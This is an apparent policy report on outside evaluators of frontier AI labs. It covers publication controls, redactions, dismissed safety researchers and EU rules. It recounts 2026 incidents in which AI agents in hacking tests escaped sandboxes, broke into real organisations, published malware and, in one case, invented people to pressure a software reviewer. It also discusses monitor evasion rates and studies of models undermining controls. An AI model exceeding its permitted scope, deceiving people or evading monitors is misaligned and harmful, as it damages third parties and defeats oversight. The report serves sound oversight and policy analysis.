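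Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, because shareholders gain when the company does well. A partner in a joint business gains in the same way. Accenture could reduce this conflict of interest, but not remove it, by publishing how much it earns from Anthropic and by keeping anyone who sells Anthropic's products out of decisions about Faculty's evaluators.

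### What the labs wanted to control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

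Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

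The labs are mainly worried about trade secrets. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab learns things a competitor would pay a lot to know, and may work for that competitor next. METR, for example, now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Technology companies normally forbid their contractors to share such information, and AI labs that hope to go public at trillion-dollar valuations have more to lose than most.

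The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a lab finds a cheaper way to train its models that also rewards them for hiding mistakes, an evaluator can hardly explain the danger without describing the method. A person who knew of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

The negotiators also discussed two ways to prevent leaks, both of which would affect the evaluators' work. One was to have lab employees observe the evaluators, which would make it harder to steal secrets but would also make it harder for a worried engineer to speak frankly. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Because so few people are qualified, that could leave some labs without an experienced evaluator, and nobody could compare two labs from the inside.

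### Approval, veto and redaction

The strictest rule is prior approval, under which the evaluator can't publish until the lab agrees. Even without refusing, the lab can delay its answer until the report is out of date.

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Under one extract, testers may use their work in research publications only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the tester discovers by using them. A finding that an unreleased model deceived its users would therefore be OpenAI's confidential information. A second extract makes the terms of the contract confidential too.

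Another, less restrictive extract exempts results that academic researchers get from the public version of a model, and it ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after such a review. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clauses, since few outsiders would otherwise have known about them.

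Critical comments can survive this process. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method of assessing the open-weight model gpt-oss, and OpenAI reviewed METR's summary before publication. METR still reported that OpenAI had not shared its risk thresholds or the reasoning behind them, and that it had implemented only eight of 17 recommendations, although these included five of the six most urgent. Readers can't tell whether the review kept out any other criticism.

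A veto is weaker than prior approval because the evaluator can publish unless the lab objects. In October, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, Reuters reported. It had accepted a similar limit for METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier still need its approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires this of new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company. New evaluators may well misunderstand what they see, but Anthropic could correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to block it. First-tier evaluators also have the most reason to please Anthropic, because they hope to move up a tier, and the rule gives them the least freedom to publish.

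When a lab redacts a report, it removes particular facts and the rest is published. Even a narrow redaction can change what readers learn. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts to get past a lab's monitoring and succeeds 30 times. The lab removes the numbers because they would help an attacker. Readers then learn that some attempts succeeded, but can't tell whether the monitor missed 3% of the attempts or 30%.

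The right to contest a redaction publicly helps with this. METR can question Anthropic's redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. In the example, the evaluator could write that it disagreed with removing the numbers and that the numbers made the monitor look considerably worse. Readers still wouldn't know the rate, but they would know which way to adjust their estimate. A lab that expects such a remark also has a reason to redact less.

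OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows redactions of confidential information, even when it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but does not allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to check them. It calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to undermine their controls and the other on tests, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable.

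| Arrangement | Does the lab approve the report? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract extracts, 2025 | Yes, in writing | Anything, since it can withhold approval |
| Anthropic's first tier, 2026 | Yes | Anything, since it can withhold approval |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Not for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Narrowly defined information; METR can object publicly |
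| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | It can't redact a finding just for being unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |

According to thezvi, Transluce can't publicly share its results about models that only OpenAI uses. If those models behaved worse than the public ones, OpenAI would learn this from Transluce, but everyone else might not. This gap is significant because the July break-in involved such a model.

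### What Apollo can repeat from conversations

Under a separate rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for a week in September. If Apollo has the monitoring records and finds the gap, it can report the failure, subject to redaction. If it doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it can't report the engineer's claim.

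Requiring some kind of confirmation makes sense because employees can be wrong, especially about another team's work. Outsiders can also hold the company to a formal statement later.

OpenAI decides whether to confirm a fact that may embarrass it. Asking for confirmation can also expose the source if only three people knew about the failure. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations have to be on record and that Apollo works on OpenAI's computers. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

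A modest improvement would be to let Apollo publish a claim, marked as unconfirmed and without naming anyone, when two or more employees had separately told it the same thing. OpenAI could add a reply. Readers could then judge the disputed fact for themselves instead of learning only that a dispute existed.

### When evaluators criticised the labs

In May 2026 METR published a critical review of a report by Anthropic, which it depends on for tokens, access and documents. Anthropic had argued in the February report that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

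Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had already shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

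METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests had suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field.

METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic first sent it and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. It recommended the first, which is useful because a lab that fixes a report after reading the criticism can otherwise make the reviewer's complaints look unfounded.

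The review is good evidence that a dependent evaluator can publish serious criticism. METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of it. Five months later, after METR had disagreed with Anthropic again in its review of the August report, Anthropic gave METR more access than any of its other evaluators.

But METR is unusual among evaluators in having rich donors and a strong reputation, so a lab that shut it out would attract a lot of attention. A small company that depended on fees might have kept quiet. Anthropic also had relatively little to lose from the May review, because METR accepted the conclusion and the model had been on sale for about three months. The review therefore doesn't show how a lab would treat an evaluator whose findings delayed a launch.

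Published reviews are also a biased sample. Estimating how often evaluators hold back because they depend on labs would require counting the criticisms they dropped or softened, and these rarely become public. METR, however, has admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its study of four companies.

A second case came in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch, in a report relayed by Infobae, that on that basis Apollo couldn't credibly judge whether OpenAI's systems follow their developers' aims. Nightingale, the AI safety group, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had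 already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the first stage of access. He said the evaluators had access to staff and to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how large the disagreement is.

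Meinke's complaint shows that Apollo, too, was willing to criticise a lab while working inside it. Chen, one of OpenAI's most senior executives, replied with a public rebuke, which shows how a lab might respond to such criticism. Apollo may be able to withstand that, but a smaller evaluator hoping for a first contract would probably be more cautious.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI defended dismissing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

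Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI was really firing him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

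Balesni had also helped with the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he was told on his last call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, and he denied doing so. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the dismissals were a warning to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

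OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who said they had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also agreed with the letter about keeping models open to monitoring and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

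OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled. Employers have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and in this case the details might be confidential. The researchers have an interest in defending their own account. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot be confident about who is right.

CNBC reported that Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals, an engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the sensible choice is to say less to evaluators.

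All three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month, although the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI could reassure its remaining staff by giving them written rules, with examples, on what they may share with evaluators, and by having someone outside the research leadership review any dismissal that involves contact with an evaluator. The protection from retaliation demanded in the September letter would fit well with these measures if it covered employees as well as evaluators.

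### Ways to reduce dependence

Anthropic thinks funding for outside evaluators should, in the long run, come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, labs would pay into a common fund and an independent board would decide which evaluators to support. Suppose five labs each paid in $20 million. If one left in anger over a report, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, but all the evaluators would share that loss, so it wouldn't fall entirely on the one that wrote the report. The UK's Alignment Project already works somewhat like this for research grants.

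Labs would have to commit money to a fund for several years at a time. Otherwise, they could shrink it whenever they found evaluators in general too troublesome. A fund also wouldn't guarantee evaluators access to the labs' models.

A lab would have less influence over its evaluator if somebody else made the choice. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that the government license independent organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the labs for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licensing body could revoke the licence of an evaluator that did so. But if each lab could pick any licensed evaluator, it could still pick the most lenient one. It would be better for the licensing body to assign the evaluator, or to let the lab reject at most one or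 two candidates.

Assigning evaluators to labs works only if there are enough evaluators. If only four were qualified to examine four labs, and each could work for one lab at a time, each lab would keep the same evaluator until two labs swapped, and no lab could get a second opinion. Labs would also have to admit people they hadn't chosen. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the teams. OpenAI could keep the right to reject a person for a stated security reason, as long as the licensing body chose the replacement.

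Guaranteed access would address METR's main fear. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbour that would not be enough for embedded evaluators, because it would protect them from bans without giving them a right to enter the building. Evaluators' contracts could run for a fixed period and list the only reasons for ending them early, such as a leak.

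The timing of contracts can also put pressure on an evaluator. As of November, OpenAI and Transluce had said only that they intended to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, so Transluce may have to write its first report while it waits to hear about the second contract. OpenAI could easily remove that pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report.

The easiest remedy to introduce is for evaluators to disclose the limits on their work, and METR, Apollo and Transluce have already negotiated versions of this. If an evaluator says what it asked for, what it received and what the lab removed, readers can judge how much to trust its conclusions. But disclosure doesn't restore the missing evidence. Readers of METR's October report on research speed know that Anthropic removed important evidence, but they still can't check the estimate.

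In such cases, the lab could let a government institute read the complete report and state publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. The institute would need staff expert enough to judge, and the lab would have to trust them with its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared details of their safeguards with the UK and US institutes.

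## Who is responsible when a partner runs the tests

An evaluator can keep all of a lab's secrets and still cause serious harm if a model attacks real systems during a hacking test. OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so it was responsible for containing the agents. When a partner runs the test, the lab and the partner each control some of the safeguards that contain the model, and each may assume that the other has checked the rest.

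### Six duties in a shared test

The table shows who held each duty in the cases that became public in 2026.

| Duty | Who held it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building a sealed environment | The partner | Irregular's environment had internet access that Anthropic thought was off |
| Switching off safeguards | The lab, or a partner the lab trusted to do it | UK AISI switched off classifiers and left the internet on |
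| Watching the run | Both the lab and the partner could | Nobody noticed the first intrusions for about three months |
| Stopping the run | The partner could shut down its machines, and the lab could cut off the model | Nobody was watching closely enough to stop the runs in time |
| Telling those affected | The lab, or UK AISI in its own test | Anthropic could not reach one of the three organisations at first |
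| Reporting publicly | The lab, or UK AISI in its own test | Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only after press reports |

### One contractor, four labs

Anthropic began reviewing its old hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Six of the 141,006 runs had led to real intrusions, all involving a test environment from Irregular, a commercial security firm. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

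Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real. The older Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after identifying its target as real, so a lab can't rely on the model to stop itself.

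In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal company data. Irregular's engineers had checked the invented company name but missed a little-known website that used it. That explains the four runs against one organisation but not the other two incidents, because Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved an open internet connection. Irregular calls the access unintentional but also says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Irregular and Anthropic may have misunderstood which kind of test this was.

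OpenAI and Meta had trouble with Irregular's tests too. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation's systems. Mann had first reported the breach in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and one of Mann's sources said the model had made changes inside those systems. According to The News, Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test. But a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own containment, its live detection of unusual behaviour and how it authorises weaker safeguards for tests. These are fair questions, because a lab that hires a contractor can still check the contractor's work.

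That week, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The Wall Street Journal had already reported this, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular says it told all the affected labs in late July. If so, it knew about Google's case when it declined to answer.

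Google notified the three companies and the authorities but thought it did not need to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped itself in each case before doing further damage. Google's argument is weak because Gemini stopped only after entering protected systems, and the controls that should have kept it off the internet had already failed.

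Irregular says it waited for its customers to comment publicly before giving its account, out of respect for their processes. A contractor that revealed its clients' accidents would probably lose clients. But if the contractor waits for the lab and the lab sees no need to disclose an accident, the public can learn of it only through leaks.

### Why nobody noticed

The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, during a security drive that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the drive missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

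A sample can easily miss something this rare. If software had read a random 1% of the 141,006 transcripts, it would have had about a 6% chance of reading any of the six bad runs. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more than half the time.

Irregular had a different problem, which was finding rare intrusions among attacks that models were supposed to make. It says the intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of the intended attacks. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs, which may contain only one real intrusion.

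A test that should have no internet access is much easier to monitor, because any outside connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing with it. Either company could have checked for such connections. Irregular was the only party that worked with all four labs, so it had the best chance of noticing that different models were leaving the same environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top labs trust with their most advanced systems. Sharing a contractor saves each lab from building its own tests, but a mistake by the contractor can affect several labs.

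### Ten runs at the UK institute

UK AISI built and ran its own test, so there could be no misunderstanding with a contractor. It compared seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

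UK AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' classifiers to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Making one organisation responsible for the whole test didn't prevent the failure.

Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about 21% of the 43 runs UK AISI did with that model. The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits.

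The agents' behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They had no live monitor for the test, and one might have caught the behaviour up to three days earlier. UK AISI told GitHub, the platform where most of the activity took place, and published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. That was much faster than Google, though a public institute has less to lose commercially.

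### The pause in outside hacking tests

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the ones it ran itself, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. The outside tests had resumed by 31 August, so the pause lasted at most 39 days.

Anthropic has not said which outside tests it lost or delayed, or whether its own staff took any of them over. Because in-house testing resumed first, the company had to rely more on its own results for much of August.

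To resume, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the main runs, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision.
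- The partner confirms that the task can be solved.
- The instructions say which targets, actions and networks are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and the run ends.

Anthropic decides case by case whether to make exceptions for tests that need internet access. It first asks whether it and the partner can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope.

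Checking that tasks can be solved is especially worthwhile. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target, and some of UK AISI's agents wrongly believed their task had no permitted solution. The check also makes the results more accurate.

These practices take time that evaluators often don't have. Irregular says a typical job involves thousands of simulations and a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. If the new checks took one day, they would take up a third to a half of that time. The extra compute should be affordable. If live monitoring added 20%, which is OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring, 1,000 runs at $10 each would cost $12,000 instead of $10,000. But someone also has to answer alerts at night and on weekends, which is hard for a small team. Anthropic does not say whether it will pay for this work or give partners longer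 testing windows.

### The evaluator's own security

A partner with access to unprotected models also has to stop other people from using them, and even a careful evaluator can fail to do so. METR reported that attackers stole an API key in March 2026 after a researcher put it on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an AI-written app had left the server open to the public for several days. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits, equivalent to 600 standard research grants of $1,000.

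METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many strange errors. The tokens were also free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on a key like this one. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. Labs that donate tokens could offer spending limits on every key they give away.

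METR sorts its information into four levels:

1. Published material.
2. Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models.
3. Results from private models or hidden reasoning, and keys to private or unprotected models.
4. Secrets such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

Only cleared staff can access the top two levels. The researcher in March did not have this clearance, which limited the damage. This protection worked less well in May, when a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database that should have held only second-level data but also contained some from the third. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

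METR had to shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. It has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time engineer. That's a noticeable expense for METR, and a smaller evaluator might not be able to afford it. A lab that wants outside evaluators to test its most dangerous models may therefore have to help pay for the evaluators' security or let them work on the lab's machines.

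### In-house tests or stricter shared controls

The case for bringing dangerous tests in-house is that one organisation builds the environment, runs the model and monitors it, so there is no partner to misunderstand and unprotected models are available in fewer places. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an in-house test. When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it found various configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

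Labs would also lose something by testing alone. Anthropic says partners provide an independent assessment and more varied environments than it could build itself. It said earlier that testing by the UK and US government institutes had "materially improved the security of our systems". The evidence from 2026 therefore supports stricter controls on everyone more than removing outsiders.

As a compromise, the lab could provide the sandbox while the partner supplies the tasks and reads the transcripts. Small evaluators would no longer each have to build and secure an environment, but the lab could see the tests and might train its next model to pass them. A partner could instead keep its own environment and use the lab as a backup, since the lab can cut off a closed model even when the partner's containment fails. Anthropic has already built a classifier for its internal tests that blocks a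 suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. To use a similar classifier with partners, Anthropic would need to know what each test allows, though a list of permitted targets might be enough.

Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That's a good rule for a lab, because the lab decides who gets an unprotected model and can withdraw it. Irregular needs to take the same view of its environments, because no customer can see what happens in other customers' tests. Before each test, the lab and the partner could write down who is responsible for each of the six duties, who can stop the run at any hour, and how soon they will tell anyone affected.

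Irregular plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers and to publish a paper on good practice. Co-founder Omer Nevo acknowledges in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* that the company has more to do. Evaluators have little shared guidance. The best practices published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, do not cover red teaming or tests of agents.

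Independent reviewers are also scarce. In August, Anthropic and UK AISI both said they planned to have METR review their incidents, and METR published its findings on OpenAI's. METR was also checking its own past evaluations, and by the end of August it had found no evidence that agents in them had hacked anyone.

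## What laws and standards require

Most of what an outside evaluator gets from a lab depends on the contract between them. By December 2026, the EU had detailed rules on what that contract should provide. In the US, Illinois, California and Congress had measures on audits, while the White House relied on a voluntary accord.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. The developer must evaluate such a model, including through simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds.

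In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission and the member states consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that sign and follow it get a lighter burden and more legal certainty. Most of the relevant developers have signed, and the Commission expects the others to report how they intend to comply.

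The AI Act requires developers to evaluate very capable models, and the specific call for outside experts comes from the Code. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Act obliges developers to use outside experts for this testing. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could still argue that thorough in-house testing is enough, though it would have to persuade the Commission.

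### What evaluators should get

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the same resources for a developer's own testers and for outside testers. Compute budgets must allow "sufficiently long model evaluation runs, parallel execution, and re-runs". Testers should also have engineering support, partly to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

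The Code requires only that the budgets be "adequate", which is vague, but it also says that testers should get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. If an attacker could use 100 million tokens per attempt, a developer would struggle to justify limiting testers to 10 million, since UK AISI found that some attacks succeed only with the larger budget.

The table compares the Code's rules with those for evaluations the Commission carries out itself. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these rules.

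| | The Code, before release | The Code, after release | The Commission's own evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The same signatories | Any developer of a general-purpose model, since August 2026 |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internals, raw reasoning and least protected version | Free access to the most capable public version and its least protected equivalent, with raw reasoning where available | Up to everything employees can use, including weights and source code |
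| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; 20 business days suits most | No set period | The Commission sets a deadline for granting access |
| Compute | "Adequate compute budgets" | No set amount | The Commission can set a minimum speed and throughput |
| Staff support | Adequate staffing and engineering support | No set amount | The developer must remove constraints that materially impede the evaluation |
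| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The same | The Commission weighs shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts from at least the past 12 months |
| Publication | Evaluators keep control, within their confidentiality duties | The developer can normally delay or block it for at most 30 business days | Appointed experts must protect confidential information |

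The independence rule is very strict if taken literally, because nearly every outside evaluator depends on the lab for a model to test, and that could count as operational dependence. Evaluators that rely mainly on a lab's fees would find the rule even harder to meet. The European Commission says the AI Office is working with experts on more specific requirements for independence and qualifications.

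### The exceptions

A developer can skip outside evaluation before release in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code. The developer must foresee no materially different risks, know of no relevant differences that would raise the risk, and find that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on "light-weight benchmarks".

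This exception saves evaluators from testing every minor update, but benchmarks that use little compute may miss important abilities. Two models could have the same score on short tasks even though only one can complete a long attack when allowed 50 million tokens.

The second exception applies if developers "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators, despite using early search efforts". The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable responds, the developer can still release the model but must account for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the duty to use them. A lab could also deter qualified evaluators by offering unattractive terms, so the AI Office should ask to see the terms as well as the advertisement.

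The Code also leaves a gap for models that a lab never releases. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that developers must complete the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. During development, they can use lighter tests that don't have to meet the rules on outside evaluators. The Code therefore probably would not have required OpenAI to have an outside evaluator test its prototype before the Hugging Face break-in.

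### Who can see the tests

Before release, developers must not undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators give "express permission". This restriction stops a lab from collecting the test questions and training its next model to pass, and lets evaluators test an idea without the company watching.

The rule is in tension with the precautions that labs adopted after July. OpenAI's monitors read what its most capable models do with tools, and any lab that wants to be able to cut off an escaping agent has to watch the run somehow. An evaluator can solve this by permitting only live safety monitoring, banning the use of the records for training, and setting a date for deleting them. A lab could reasonably refuse to provide an unprotected model without such monitoring.

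After a model's release, the Code lets developers access, store and analyse evaluation results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They need the evaluators' express permission to train on the tests.

The Code also bars developers from retaliating, legally or technically, against these later evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

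This is much better protection than most researchers have under the labs' usual terms, but it covers only the evaluators a developer selects, and not, for example, a graduate student who tests the public model independently. The developer must publish its selection criteria and admit an "adequate number" of evaluators, but it could comply while admitting very few.

### What the Commission learns about resources

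Developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office a report on each new systemic-risk model. The report describes the access and other resources that in-house testers and outside evaluators each had. The developer can let the outside evaluators report theirs directly to the AI Office.

This could be the Code's most useful rule for seeing how labs divide testing capacity. Suppose a lab's own team had eight weeks and gave each agent 100 million tokens per attempt, while outside evaluators had four days and 5 million tokens per attempt. A reader who saw only the two test results might think the outside evaluators had independently confirmed that the model was safe. The AI Office would see that their test was much weaker.

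The public may not see this comparison. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, but the published summary only has to describe the results and protections in general terms. The full report may also come too late to prevent a bad release, because it is due when the model goes on the market, and a developer acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version.

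Under the Code, senior management must oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate staff, money, information and compute, but the Code sets no percentage. It presumes that a large developer has divided responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. If OpenAI has put safety under its chief research officer, as Intelligibberish reported, it would need a separate executive to monitor risk in order to qualify for the presumption.

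### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps these powers in reserve. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

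The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, because he represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. Some of the questions concerned outside evaluations. According to Nemko Digital, which advises on AI rules, the Commission asked what access outside evaluators had and what developers did about their recommendations.

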